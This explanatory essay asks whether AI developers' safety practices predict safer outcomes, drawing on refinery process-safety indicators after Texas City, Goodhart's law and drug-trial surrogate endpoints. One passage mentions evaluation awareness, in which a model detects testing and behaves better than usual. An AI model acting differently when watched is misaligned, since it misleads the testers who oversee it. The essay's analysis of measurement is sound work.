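# Do the Safety Practices AI Developers Adopt Predict Safer Outcomes?

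## Safety practices, safety outcomes and the link between them

Safety practices are the steps AI developers take to reduce the risks of their systems. Developers test models before release, let outside researchers look for dangerous behaviour, publish rules about when they will hold a model back, and protect employees who report problems. Safety outcomes are the harm, or the serious loss of safety, that does or does not occur afterwards. Anyone can count practices within months, but the outcomes that worry people most, such as an attack planned with a model's help or a system that its operators can no longer control, are rare and may take years to appear.

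This delay matters to people who have to make decisions now. A foundation wants to know this year whether the projects it funded are making AI development safer. A regulator has to choose which company to inspect. A forecaster has to estimate the probability of a serious accident before 2030. They cannot wait for the outcome, so they use something that already exists, usually a practice, as a proxy (a measure used in place of one that is slower or harder to get). We need evidence to judge whether a given proxy deserves that trust, and older industries have been working on this question for decades.

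### Leading and lagging indicators

*Developing process safety indicators*, a 2006 guide from Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), advised chemical plants to keep two kinds of measure for every important safeguard. A leading indicator uses routine checks to show whether people are doing what the safeguard depends on, such as testing alarms on schedule. A lagging indicator records incidents in which the safeguard failed to achieve its purpose, including near misses and other incidents that hurt nobody.

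The distinction between leading and lagging indicators is not always clear. In *Thinking about process safety indicators*, the sociologist Andrew Hopkins (2009) identified three types of measure in HSE's guide: safety activity (the share of alarm tests that staff finish on time), faults that it uncovers (the share of alarms that fail a test), and failures in use (alarms that don't sound when needed). Under HSE's formal definition, an alarm that fails its test is a leading indicator. But HSE also describes leading indicators as measures of inputs and lagging indicators as measures of outcomes, which would make the same failed test a lagging indicator. Hopkins saw little point in defining the terms precisely.

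Both descriptions are partly right. A failed safeguard is a lagging indicator of the practice that should have kept it working and a leading indicator of the harm it should have prevented. For example, if a user gets past an AI developer's filter against requests for help with weapons but does nothing with the answer, the breach is evidence of a weakness in the developer's past work and of a risk that the next user will cause harm. Even injuries can be leading indicators. *The Role of Leading and Lagging Indicators in OSH Performance Management* (2020) relays the argument that a company treats past injuries this way when it uses them to judge the probability of similar ones. Practitioners still disagree about how to classify near misses. *How to Put Leading Indicators into Practice*, from the US public health agency CDC, reports this disagreement among the participants in one research project.

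Hopkins thought it more useful to ask whether events happen often enough to give a rate. A whole industry may have a meaningful yearly death rate while a single site goes for years without a death. Where a meaningful rate exists, it is better evidence of safety than the practices are. Hopkins put deaths in Chinese coal mines at well over 10,000 a year. He argued that if the mines doubled their safety audits and the death rate did not change, nobody should conclude that safety had improved.

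When serious accidents are rare, a single year without one is very little evidence of lower risk. Suppose that they happen at random, once every ten years on average. The chance of a year without one is e^(−0.1), or about 90 per cent. If the risk were halved, that chance would rise only to about 95 per cent. It would take about thirty accident-free years in a row to rule out, at the usual 95 per cent level, a rate as high as one accident a decade, but AI developers replace their models within months.

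For such cases, Hopkins advised tracing an accident's causes back only as far as necessary to find something countable, and how far back that is matters a great deal.

### From a pledge to an outcome

Five links connect what a developer promises with what happens in the world. Outside testing before release looks like this at each of them:

1. **Pledge.** A company announces that outsiders will test its most capable models before release.
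2. **Published rule.** The company writes down which models this covers, how much time and access the testers get, and what follows from a bad result.
3. **Practice carried out.** The testers get their access and do the work.
4. **Effect on the system's behaviour.** The developer acts on the findings, and the model it releases is harder to misuse or less likely to do damage by itself.
5. **Outcome.** Less harm occurs than would have occurred without the testing.

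A company can succeed at one step and fail at the next. It may never turn its pledge into a rule, or may write a rule that exempts the models it uses only in-house. Even with a good rule, it may cut testing to a few days to meet a launch date, or testers may receive a different version of the model from the one customers get.

Even when a company tests a model, the testing may not make it safer. The testers may look in the wrong place, or the model may detect that it is being tested (which researchers call evaluation awareness) and behave better than usual. The testers may also find a serious fault, and the company may release the model anyway. Hopkins noticed the same gap between testing and safety in industrial plants, where a company can keep to its testing schedule and find that many of the items tested fail.

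Safety outcomes may not improve even when a model behaves better. Harm can still come from a competitor's model, a stolen copy, or a use that no tester thought of. Accidents may also increase if ten times as many people use a product, even though each use has become safer.

A pledge is weaker evidence of a safer outcome than a completed test, if only because it is more steps away from the outcome and any step can fail. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each link leads to the next 80 per cent of the time, independently of the others. A pledge, four steps from the outcome, then leads to it about 41 per cent of the time (0.8⁴), and a completed test, two steps away, does so 64 per cent of the time. Nobody knows the real figures for AI, and they surely differ between practices.

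Evidence about one link should therefore not be assumed to apply to another. Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) take a similar view in *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies on the evaluation and safety of language models. They recommend reporting a model's capability, the robustness of its behaviour and its developer's disclosures separately rather than in one safety score. Their audit of ten models is exploratory, so it illustrates the recommendation more than it tests it.

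### Measuring, predicting and causing

People use the word "valid" for several properties of an indicator. Construct validity means that it measures what it claims to measure, and predictive validity means that it forecasts the later outcome. Both differ from a causal effect, which a practice has if doing more of it changes the outcome.

A careful count of outside tests, with a minimum test length and a check on testers' access, would have good construct validity as a measure of outside testing. But it would not predict safety outcomes if all companies tested about equally, or if the testers kept missing the faults that matter. The length of a company's safety reports would be a poor measure of care, but it might still predict fewer accidents, because companies with money for long reports may also have money for careful engineering. A forecaster could then use report length, even though adding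 fifty pages to a report would not prevent any accidents.

A practice can also work and yet appear useless or harmful in the data. Suppose outside testing halves the number of serious incidents. Company A has a very capable model and a huge number of users, and testing cuts its incidents from 40 to 20. Company B has a weak model and few users, does no testing, and has 10. In a comparison of the two, testing goes with twice as many incidents. This is called confounding by exposure, and it happens when those who adopt more practices also face more risk. It is a serious obstacle in AI, where the few developers with the strongest models are also under the most pressure to test them.

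Drug researchers have developed statistical tests for whether a stand-in measure can replace the outcome that patients care about. AI measurement is at a much earlier stage. A review cited by Ulurmak and Kurban examined 445 articles on benchmarks, the standard tests for language models, and found that only 16 per cent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results.

### When an indicator becomes a target

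The example of the long safety report also shows that a good predictor can be a useless target. Report length distinguishes richer and more careful companies from the rest only as long as nobody rewards it, because once a regulator requires a hundred pages, every company will write that many.

The economist Charles Goodhart described this pattern in 1975 from his experience of monetary policy. In the early 1970s, as he recounts in *Goodhart's law* (2018), central banks began to control inflation through targets for the money supply. Each bank picked the measure of money that had had the most stable relationship with national income. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, and in most countries the breakdown was worst for the measure the bank had picked. Goodhart's law is his remark that a pattern found in past statistics "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it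 for control purposes". Marilyn Strathern later restated it in its popular form, that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. Goodhart's original remark is about a statistical relationship, so it bears directly on predictive validity.

Goodhart meant the line as a joke with some limited observation behind it, and he acknowledges that the oil shock and other upheavals of 1973–74 would have weakened the relationships anyway. Another reason for caution is that a bank that picks the measure with the best record picks it partly for luck that won't last. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) treats this as one of several ways a metric can fail. A metric can also fail when people push it beyond the range in which the relationship was observed, when they change a measure that never caused the outcome, or when someone games it. Only gaming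 involves bad faith. Goodhart adds that the authorities may overlook manipulation because they, too, like to show that their targets are met.

The social scientist Donald Campbell made a wider claim than Goodhart's in a 1976 paper, reprinted as Campbell (2011). He wrote that the more a quantitative social indicator is used in decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it, and the more it will "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". Goodhart's formulation doesn't include this second effect, the damage to the activity itself. Campbell's clearest example comes from Texarkana, where schools hired contractors to teach children who had fallen behind and paid them according to the pupils' gains on a test. The contractors taught the answers to items on the final test, so the scores no longer measured what the children knew, and the teaching got worse. Campbell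 called his evidence mostly anecdotal.

Measures of safety activity are especially easy to raise without improving safety. Hopkins pointed out that a manager who has to train more people can in good conscience shorten the course. Understating the number of equipment failures takes some dishonesty. By the same reasoning, an AI developer that is credited for the number of outside tests it commissions can order more, shorter tests without lying.

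### The case for counting practices

Practices are still worth counting because they are visible early, while a company can change course. HSE objected to relying on failure data because operators then learn of a weakness in a plant only after something has gone wrong, and because it is often a matter of chance whether a failure ends in a minor incident or a catastrophe. It described discovering a weakness through a major incident as "too late and too costly". The argument is stronger where the harm is irreversible, since a lagging indicator of such harm arrives too late for anyone to use.

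Companies also control their practices. Hopkins gives the example of a personnel manager, who can do little about the number of gas leaks at a site but can make sure that safety-critical jobs have enough staff. Similarly, an AI developer cannot control how other people use its model or what a rival releases, but it can decide whether testers get three days or three weeks.

Both arguments show that people need an early measure, not that practices forecast outcomes. The safety centre at IChemE, the Institution of Chemical Engineers, calls leading measures proactive but "not predictive of the future". The Campbell Institute is a workplace-safety body with a project to promote leading indicators, yet its *Transforming EHS through Leading Indicators* (2013) lists the lack of a reliable, consistent relationship between leading and lagging performance as a problem. These are practitioners' judgements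 rather than findings from controlled studies, but they come from people who favour leading indicators and had good reason to report a firm link if they had one.

### Prediction and accountability

Much of the disagreement goes away once the purpose is clear. Suppose a company promised its outside testers four weeks and gave them four days. A regulator or a journalist can hold it to account for breaking its promise, whether or not any harm followed. Holding a company to account this way requires a practice within its control, a clear rule, and a way for outsiders to check compliance. Nobody has to show that four weeks of testing prevents accidents, although a regulator who makes the rule compulsory should have some reason to think it does.

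A forecaster needs a measure that correlates with the outcome. That measure may well be something no single company controls, such as the number of people who use AI agents or how easily thieves can copy a model. A low grade on a scorecard such as the AI Safety Index can therefore be a fair criticism of a company but a poor basis for estimating the chance of an accident there. To use the grade for that estimate, a forecaster would need evidence that earlier grades correlated with later outcomes.

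The two uses also conflict, because accountability creates the pressure that Goodhart and Campbell described. Hopkins urged extreme care in tying bonuses to measures of safety activity, and thought that the first response to a poor figure should be to find the reason, which may be a shortage of staff or money. Participants in the research that CDC describes disagreed on whether leading indicators belong in senior managers' performance reviews.

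Campbell observed that people in Chicago trusted the census and suspected the vote counts, even though the vote counts had far more elaborate safeguards. He thought they were right, because votes decided jobs, money and power, while politicians had until recently made no use of the census figures. A regulator that wants to forecast as well as enforce therefore has reason to keep some measures out of its rewards and penalties, even though it then can't use those measures to put pressure on companies.

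## The Texas City refinery explosion and process safety indicators

On 23 March 2005, an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, killed 15 people and injured another 180. The refinery's injury rate at the time was a third of the industry average, and BP paid the whole workforce a bonus for its low 2004 rate. After the accident, the oil and chemical industries developed indicators, separate from injury rates, for the hazards that cause explosions. Researchers have since disagreed about what those indicators measure and have found it very hard to show that they predict accidents.

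### A refinery with a good injury record

The US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB) investigated the accident for two years. Its *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007) describes how operators restarted a 170-foot distillation tower after maintenance. They pumped flammable liquid into it for more than three hours with the outlet valve closed. At one point the liquid stood at 158 feet while the control system displayed 7.9 feet, and a separate high-level alarm never sounded. The liquid ran over the top of the tower, and the relief valves released it to a stack that had no flare to burn it off. It shot out of the stack and formed a cloud of vapour, which an idling diesel truck probably ignited. All of the dead were contractors working in or near temporary trailers that BP had placed close by.

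BP's managers had plenty of warning that the refinery was unsafe. Losses of containment, in which material escapes from the pipes and vessels that should hold it, rose from 399 in 2002 to 607 in 2004. Staff closed 95 per cent of their process safety action items in 2002, but only 79 per cent in 2004. Three workers died at the site in 2004. Eight days before the explosion, one of the key risks listed in the refinery's safety plan was that the site would probably "kill someone in the next 12-18 months".

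The injury rate, however, was improving. It excluded deaths, so the three in 2004 did not affect it. In July of that year the site's managers reported a "best ever" rate to the visiting head of BP's refining and marketing business. One of BP's safety executives later told CSB that the company's leaders had considered stepping in at Texas City but held back because injury rates had improved. The leaders therefore got no warning from the injury rate and took it as a reason not to act on other warnings.

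### Why falls reveal little about explosions

Safety engineers distinguish personal safety from process safety. Personal safety concerns trips, falls, vehicle accidents and similar events that usually hurt one person at a time. Process safety concerns the fires, explosions and toxic releases that can arise from the materials a plant handles. Most injuries come from personal safety hazards, so an overall injury rate mainly reflects how well a company manages those.

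A refinery's total injury count can fall while the risk of an explosion rises. Suppose a refinery has 100 injuries in a year, 98 from falls and similar accidents and two from leaks or fires. The next year, a campaign on ladders and footwear halves the first group to 49, while neglected maintenance doubles the second to four. The total drops from 100 to 53, so managers see a 47 per cent improvement even though an explosion has probably become more likely.

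Personal injuries and process accidents also have different causes, so a measure that prevents crushed toes, such as safety boots, doesn't help keep a level gauge accurate. Texas City had a large programme in which people watched colleagues at work and corrected unsafe behaviour, with 48,000 observations recorded in 2004. According to the CSB, the programme did not typically examine safety systems, management activities or anything else to do with process safety. More observations would therefore not necessarily have led anyone to check the level gauge on the tower.

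Part of the confusion comes from the Heinrich triangle, a well-known diagram that shows many minor accidents at the bottom and a few major ones at the top. Hopkins cites Andrew Hale's view that many people misread it to mean that minor accidents are early signs of major ones. Unlike a sprained ankle, a small leak can be an early sign of a large one. Hopkins points out that nobody in aviation would judge the safety of an airline's flights by how often its staff get hurt at work.

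Texas City shows that a refinery can have a very good injury rate and a very high risk of disaster. It cannot alone show that injury rates and explosions are unrelated across all refineries, because investigators study the plants that blew up, and there may be many others with low injury rates and no explosions. Hopkins found the same combination at Esso's Longford gas plant in Australia, which exploded after years of excellent injury figures. After an explosion killed 23 people at a Phillips plant in Texas in 1989, the federal workplace regulator OSHA concluded that the petrochemical industry as a whole had fewer accidents than the rest of manufacturing by the usual measures. OSHA promised to consider the risk of catastrophe when choosing sites to inspect, but it kept concentrating on sites with high injury rates. Between 1995 and the Texas City explosion, its federal inspectors made no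 planned comprehensive process safety inspection of any oil refinery.

BP also rewarded the wrong measure. In 2003 and 2004 the injury rate was the only safety measure in the refinery's bonus scheme, and it counted for 10 per cent of the bonus, against 50 per cent for cost reduction. Hopkins thought even this small weight had helped push the reported rate down, perhaps because a bonus also works as praise. The site's process safety manager said that the closure of action items had fallen since managers removed it from the bonus formula in 2003. Some of the good injury figures may not have been real, because the 2005 safety plan also warned that the site was failing to report all incidents "in fear of consequences".

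The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007) examined all five of BP's American refineries. It is usually called the Baker Panel after its chairman, former US secretary of state James Baker. Izundu, reporting in the *Oil & Gas Journal*, quoted the panel's conclusion that BP had mistaken improving injury rates for a sign of acceptable process safety. The panel recommended dedicated indicators of process safety and wanted a significant part of refinery managers' pay to depend on them.

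### Two indicators for each barrier

Britain's HSE had already given BP similar advice. After investigating accidents at the company's Grangemouth refinery in Scotland, it concluded that BP needed separate indicators for major hazards. HSE's 2006 guide on process safety indicators, HSG254, turned this into a method for the whole industry. It treats a plant as having several barriers between a hazard and a disaster, any of which can have weaknesses. The guide pairs a leading and a lagging indicator for each important barrier, which HSE calls "dual assurance".

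Once a company has decided who will be responsible for the indicators, the remaining steps could be applied to the level instruments on the Texas City tower roughly like this:

1. **Scope.** The tower can release flammable liquid if operators overfill it, so managers include it, and startups in particular.
2. **The barrier and its purpose.** Inspection and maintenance of the instruments form the barrier. Its purpose is that operators always see the true level and hear an alarm if it gets too high. The lagging indicator is the number of startups in which the level goes beyond what the gauge can read or an alarm fails to sound.
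3. **Critical elements.** Technicians must test the instruments on schedule and repair any faults before a startup. The leading indicator is the share of tests and repairs that they finish on time.
4. **Collecting the data.** The control computer already stores the tower's levels. Somebody has to pass the figures to a manager with the authority to stop a startup.
5. **Review.** Managers compare the two indicators. If technicians do every test on time and the alarms still fail in use, the tests are probably missing the fault. If the tests are late and nothing has failed yet, the plant may just have been lucky.

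Both indicators would have been very poor. The CSB found that in the five years before the explosion, the liquid rose above the gauge's range in more than three-quarters of the tower's startups and stayed there for over an hour in nearly half. Operators did not report these events, and managers did not look for them in the computer's records. Managers knew before the last startup that the level gauge was faulty, but nobody repaired it.

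This exercise benefits from hindsight, however, because it starts from the barrier that failed. Indicators of this kind can only cover hazards that someone has already thought of, and the refinery's hazard analysis had not identified overfilling the tower as a possible cause of a release. A manager who followed HSE's method in 2004 might therefore have chosen a different barrier and produced reassuring figures about it.

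The paperwork was also unreliable. The CSB found that staff at Texas City had ticked off startup steps they had not carried out and had marked an outdated procedure as current. A leading indicator based on those forms would have counted skipped steps as completed.

### The four tiers of API 754

CSB's *Status Change Summary* records that the agency asked two organisations to write a standard on process safety indicators together: the American Petroleum Institute (API), which is the oil industry's trade association, and the United Steelworkers union. API issued the first edition of its Recommended Practice 754 in 2010. The standard sorts indicators into four tiers:

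| Tier | What companies count | Intended use |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Losses of containment with more serious consequences | Public reporting |
| 2 | Losses of containment with less serious consequences | Public reporting |
| 3 | Challenges to safety systems, such as operation beyond a safe limit | Within the site |
| 4 | Performance of safety management, such as overdue inspections | Within the site |

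The upper tiers cover rarer, more serious events, and the lower tiers cover more frequent events that may lead to them. Chemical Processing's *Bolster Your Lead Process Safety Metrics* describes Tiers 1 and 2 as lagging measures and Tiers 3 and 4 as options for leading measures.

The public therefore sees the outcomes but not most of the practices. According to API (2026), Tier 3 and 4 indicators suit internal use because they are unique to individual facilities. One refinery's 95 per cent score for inspections can't be meaningfully compared with another's if one of them inspects far more equipment, or inspects it more thoroughly. Scorecards that rank AI developers on their practices have to make this kind of comparison.

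Even a count of outcomes depends on definitions. The fourth edition of the standard, from August 2026, raises the cost thresholds for Tier 1 and 2 events in line with inflation. Otherwise, a fire that does the same physical damage would become more likely to cross the threshold every year, and safety would seem to get worse. The Baker Panel also had to decide what counted as a fire for BP's new indicator. According to Hopkins, its definition covered a short circuit in an electrical switch but not a fire in an office rubbish bin.

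### The argument over leading and lagging

The panel also criticised BP for relying on lagging indicators. Hopkins thought that this confused the distinction between leading and lagging indicators with the one between personal and process safety. Injury rates are lagging, but they misled BP because they measured personal safety. A leading indicator of personal safety, such as the number of ladder inspections, would have been just as misleading. The new measure that the panel considered most important, a combined count of fires, explosions, losses of containment and process-related injuries, was also lagging. Texas City had several hundred losses of containment a year, more than enough to calculate a meaningful rate, which Hopkins preferred to any count of audits or tests.

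*Safety Science* published his paper in 2009 and devoted a special issue to responses from academics and practitioners, but these did not settle the matter. Some specialists define a leading indicator as one that changes before safety changes, and a lagging indicator as one that changes afterwards. Under this definition, nobody can call an indicator leading until they have compared it with later accidents. HSE's guide labels an indicator according to what it measures, before anyone has collected data. An inspection count can easily be leading in HSE's sense without changing before safety does.

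Practitioners also disagree about whether the industry neglects leading or lagging indicators. Chemical Processing compares the continuing attention to lagging measures to driving with one's eyes on the rear-view mirror. *Why a near miss is never a leading indicator*, a paper from the process safety conference *Hazards 26*, treats a near miss as the unwanted result of a failed barrier and argues that companies undervalue lagging indicators. The driving comparison is weaker than it sounds, because a count of inspections shows only what staff have done so far, not what lies ahead. Data are needed to determine whether that count predicts next year's accidents.

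### Tests of prediction

Major explosions are so rare that testing the link directly against them is close to impossible. The CSB cites a count of 144 refineries in the United States. Suppose half of them adopted a practice that cut each refinery's rate of major explosions from one every 100 years to one every 200 years. The country would then have about one major explosion a year. Researchers would need almost seventy explosions, which would take more than sixty years, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance.

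Much of the research therefore uses construction projects, where injuries are more common, but those injuries mostly concern personal safety. After the Texas City explosion, a leading indicator that predicted falls on a building site would still need separate evidence that it predicts explosions.

Lingard, Hallowell and colleagues (2017), in *Leading or Lagging?*, tracked safety indicators over time on one large infrastructure project. Unlike a comparison of yearly totals, this design can show which measure changes first. Some of the supposedly leading indicators followed injuries. One project can't establish how common this is, but it does show that calling an indicator "leading" doesn't guarantee that it changes before injuries do.

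*Utilizing construction safety leading and lagging indicators to measure project safety performance* (2019) compared 47 projects within a single company. It used four zero-inflated Poisson models, which are designed for counts with many zeros, such as injuries on small projects. It advised that studies covering many employers are more likely to have enough statistical power to show a relationship. A company that finds no link in its own records has learned little, because a real link could easily go undetected in so few cases.

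The wider literature is also inconclusive. In *Predicting Construction Safety Performance*, a doctoral thesis at the University of Colorado, Alruqi wrote that researchers had found inconsistent relationships between leading and lagging indicators. Swuste and colleagues reviewed the scientific and professional literature on process safety indicators and thought that many of those used in industry had a doubtful relation to how accidents happen.

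Poor data may explain some of this. *The use and abuse of safety indicators* (Oswald, Zhang and colleagues, 2018), a study of construction in Australia, found that the common indicators were open to manipulation and misinterpretation. If site managers inflate the number of inspections and workers hide minor injuries, the records could fail to show a real relationship between inspections and injuries. Injury rates on a single project are also noisy. So the research has not shown that leading indicators are useless, but a claim that a particular one predicts accidents still needs evidence.

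### When accidents cause safety activity

A plausible explanation for Lingard and colleagues' result is that managers react to injuries. After a month with many injuries, they hold more safety meetings, order more inspections and send people on courses. The accidents would then cause the safety activity, which is called reverse causation. This differs from confounding by exposure, in which a company has both more practices and more accidents because it faces more risk.

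Suppose a building site averages four injuries a month, with the number varying by chance. Managers normally hold ten safety briefings a month, but hold twenty after any month with eight or more injuries. Suppose also that the briefings have no effect at all. Three different comparisons would give three different impressions:

- Over time, the number of briefings rises after injuries, so it looks like a lagging indicator.
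- After a month with eight injuries, the next month will probably be closer to the average of four. Injuries fall just after the extra briefings, which therefore seem to work.
- Across several sites with the same policy, the more dangerous ones have more bad months and so hold more briefings. Briefings then seem to go with danger.

In the second comparison, the briefings come before the improvement, so knowing which came first is not enough. It would help to compare sites that started the extra briefings at times unrelated to their recent injuries, for example in random order. Companies rarely introduce safety measures this way, because waiting after an accident looks negligent.

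Texas City went through a similar sequence in 2004. A pipe rupture in March caused a fire that did $30 million of damage, a contractor fell to his death in May, and steam and hot water fatally burned two workers in September. That year, critical audits and then the accidents led managers to start a campaign for compliance with safety rules and introduce a new disciplinary policy. Nearly all employees also received training in safe behaviour. This new safety activity came shortly before the worst accident in the refinery's recent history, but the timing does not show that it caused the explosion. According to the CSB, these programmes concentrated on whether workers followed the rules, while the equipment and the management of process safety continued to deteriorate.

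## How drug trials test a stand-in measure

Drug researchers routinely assign treatments at random, whereas AI developers rarely introduce safety measures that way. The researchers have therefore been able to check many times whether an early measurement, called a surrogate endpoint, predicts the outcome that patients care about. For example, blood pressure can stand in for heart attacks, and tumour shrinkage for survival. DeMets, Psaty and Fleming explain in *When Can Intermediate Outcomes Be Used as Surrogate Outcomes?* that surrogates are appealing because trials that wait for the outcome itself need more patients, time and money.

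### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

Many people who survive a heart attack later have extra heartbeats that start in the heart's lower chambers. Fleming and DeMets (1996), in *Surrogate End Points in Clinical Trials*, report that people with these extra beats have an almost fourfold higher risk of dying from heart problems. Doctors hoped that suppressing the beats would prevent deaths. Three drugs, encainide, flecainide and moricizine, suppressed them well, and the US Food and Drug Administration approved all three for patients with life-threatening or severe symptoms. More than 200,000 Americans a year eventually took the drugs, although nobody had tested whether they saved lives.

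The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) began to test this in June 1987. Twenty-seven clinical centres took part, according to Veeva's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*, a copy of the trial's registry entry. Doctors first gave patients a drug openly to see whether it suppressed their extra beats. They then randomly assigned the patients whose extra beats were suppressed to receive either a drug or a placebo, without patients or doctors knowing who got which.

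In April 1989 the investigators stopped giving patients encainide and flecainide because too many were dying. In the final count summarised by Journal Watch (1991), 63 of the 755 patients on the two drugs died over an average of ten months (8.3 per cent), compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5 per cent). The investigators later found a higher risk of death with moricizine as well.

Everyone in the comparison had already responded to a drug, so a failure to improve the surrogate can't explain the deaths. Arrhythmia, which doctors had expected the drugs to prevent, killed 43 patients on the drugs and 16 on placebo. Fainting, heart failure and non-fatal heart attacks were about equally common in both groups, so a doctor who watched for these milder events, as a refinery manager watches for small leaks, would have had no warning.

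### Why surrogates fail

"A correlate does not a surrogate make", Fleming and DeMets wrote. They described four ways in which a measurement can go with the outcome across patients and still mislead people about a treatment:

- The surrogate may be a by-product of the disease, so that changing it does nothing about the cause.
- The disease may do harm in several ways, and the treatment may block only the one that the surrogate reflects.
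- The treatment may help in a way that the surrogate misses. In children with a rare immune disorder, interferon cut serious infections by 70 per cent but had no detectable effect on the laboratory measures that researchers had first planned to rely on.
- The treatment may have effects unrelated to the disease. In a trial of 202 women with osteoporosis, sodium fluoride raised the density of bone in the spine by 35 per cent. The women who took it had 163 new spinal fractures, against 136 on placebo, and 72 other fractures, against 24. The researchers concluded that fluoride had made the bones brittle.

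Fleming and DeMets thought unintended effects of the treatment were usually the most plausible explanation, though they admitted they could only speculate about individual drugs. A safety practice can have unintended effects too. For example, if a model passes a demanding test, its developer may feel confident enough to release it to far more people.

A surrogate can also work for one treatment and fail for another. Fleming and DeMets cite an analysis of 50 trials of diets and drugs that lowered cholesterol by 10 per cent on average. Deaths from coronary heart disease fell by 9 per cent, but deaths from other causes rose by 24 per cent, and overall mortality rose by 1 per cent. In a later trial, a different drug, simvastatin, lowered cholesterol by 25 per cent and deaths by 30 per cent. Evidence that cholesterol predicts simvastatin's benefit would have been a poor reason to trust cholesterol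 as a surrogate for the older treatments.

### Prentice's criteria

The biostatistician Ross Prentice proposed a formal test in 1989. A surrogate is valid for a given treatment, in his definition, if a test for any effect on the surrogate is also a valid test for any effect on the outcome. Let Z be the treatment (1 for the drug, 0 for the placebo), S the surrogate and T the true outcome. P(T | S) stands for the distribution of outcomes among patients with a given value of the surrogate. Statisticians check four conditions:

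1. P(S | Z) ≠ P(S): the treatment changes the surrogate.
2. P(T | Z) ≠ P(T): the treatment changes the outcome.
3. P(T | S) ≠ P(T): the surrogate goes with the outcome.
4. P(T | S, Z) = P(T | S): among patients with the same value of the surrogate, it makes no difference to the outcome whether they had the treatment.

The last condition is the hardest to meet. The surrogate must capture the treatment's full effect on the outcome, which it normally won't do if the drug has a lethal side effect.

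These conditions are hard to verify. Buyse, Molenberghs and colleagues (2000), in *The validation of surrogate endpoints in meta-analyses of randomized experiments*, applied them to two large trials of chemotherapy for ovarian cancer. The surrogate was the time until the cancer progressed, and the outcome was survival. The treatment had a clear effect on the surrogate (α = 0.228 on a logarithmic scale, p = 0.013), but its effect on survival fell just short of statistical significance (β = 0.149, p = 0.079), so strictly speaking the surrogate did not meet the conditions. But meeting them requires firm evidence about the outcome, and researchers who have that evidence no longer need a surrogate.

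Full capture is also hard to prove, because a test can fail to detect an effect that remains. Laurence Freedman and colleagues therefore suggested estimating the proportion of the treatment's effect that the surrogate explains, as 1 − βₛ/β, where β is the treatment's effect on the outcome and βₛ is the effect that remains after adjusting for the surrogate. In the ovarian cancer trials the estimate was 134 per cent, though a true proportion can't exceed 100 per cent, and the confidence interval ran from 73 to 195 per cent.

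Buyse and Molenberghs (1998), in *Criteria for the Validation of Surrogate Endpoints in Randomized Experiments*, proposed replacing it with two numbers. The relative effect, β/α, is the treatment's effect on the outcome divided by its effect on the surrogate. The adjusted association measures how closely the surrogate and the outcome are related in individual patients after accounting for treatment. For ovarian cancer the adjusted association was 0.94, close to the maximum of 1, so a patient whose cancer took longer to progress very probably lived longer. The relative effect was 0.65. To apply that figure to a new drug, researchers would have to assume that the ratio stays the same across trials, but Buyse and Molenberghs had estimated it from a single pair of effects.

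### From patients to trials

A surrogate can therefore predict outcomes at two levels. At the individual level, patients with better surrogate values have better outcomes. At the trial level, treatments that improve the surrogate more also improve the outcome more. Judging a new treatment by its effect on the surrogate requires evidence at the trial level.

The individual-level link may come from something the treatment doesn't affect. Suppose people with badly scarred hearts have more extra beats and also die sooner. Counting extra beats will then identify the patients in most danger, but a drug that removes the extra beats will leave the scars in place.

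AIDS research shows that a measure can track how sick patients are without reliably predicting whether a treatment will help them. Patients with fewer CD4 cells, a type of immune cell, were closer to serious illness, so researchers tried the cell count as a surrogate. Fleming and DeMets compared 16 major trials. Treatment significantly improved the count in 13 of them but delayed AIDS or death in only seven of those 13, and they likened predictions this accurate to tossing a coin.

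Trial-level validation uses the effects themselves as data. For each trial i, researchers estimate the effect on the surrogate, αᵢ, and the effect on the outcome, βᵢ. They then fit a line through the pairs:

βᵢ = c + d·αᵢ + error

The trial-level R² is the share of the variation in βᵢ that this line explains. For a single surrogate, it is the squared correlation between the two sets of effects. Burzykowski considers a surrogate valid at the trial level when this R² is close to 1. Adding patients to a trial makes its point on the graph more precise but doesn't add another point.

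This means the method needs many trials. Buyse and colleagues had four ovarian cancer trials with a total of 1,194 patients, but four data points were too few. So they treated each clinical centre in the two larger trials as a separate unit, which gave them 50 data points in all. They could do this because the trials had compared the two treatments within centres. They also preferred trials that differed in their patients and methods, since a relationship that holds despite such differences is more likely to hold in the next trial.

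R² alone doesn't tell a doctor how much improvement in the surrogate is enough. Burzykowski and Buyse (2006), in *Surrogate threshold effect*, proposed a measure for this purpose: the smallest effect on the surrogate from which researchers can confidently predict some benefit to patients. In the notation above, with positive numbers meaning improvement, it is roughly

α* = (z·√v − c) / d

√v is the typical size of the prediction error, and z depends on the confidence required (1.645 for one-sided 95 per cent confidence). Suppose c is zero, each point gained on the surrogate goes with half a point on the outcome, and √v is 2. The threshold is then 1.645 × 2 / 0.5, or about 6.6 points. Halving the slope would double the threshold to about 13.2 points. If the threshold is higher than any improvement a treatment can achieve, the surrogate is useless on its own, even if the correlation is real.

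### The surrogate paradox

In the surrogate paradox, a treatment improves the surrogate, the surrogate goes with good outcomes, and the treatment still does harm. Here is an invented trial of a heart drug with 1,000 patients in each group:

| | Placebo | Drug |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with a regular heartbeat | 500 | 800 |
| Deaths among them | 25 (5%) | 88 (11%) |
| Patients with an irregular heartbeat | 500 | 200 |
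| Deaths among them | 75 (15%) | 42 (21%) |
| All deaths | 100 | 130 |

Patients with a regular heartbeat are less likely to die in both groups, and the drug gives many more patients a regular heartbeat. If nothing else had changed, deaths would have fallen from 100 to 70. But the drug also adds six percentage points to every patient's risk of death, which means 60 more deaths. The total therefore rises to 130, though someone who saw only the heartbeats would recommend the drug.

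Full capture fails here because patients with the same heartbeat die more often on the drug. But the paradox can occur even when full capture holds. Buyse and Molenberghs constructed data in which full capture held for a surrogate with three levels and the treatment clearly changed the surrogate, yet 280 of 500 patients in each group had the event. The treatment had moved patients from the middle level towards both extremes, and the effects cancelled out.

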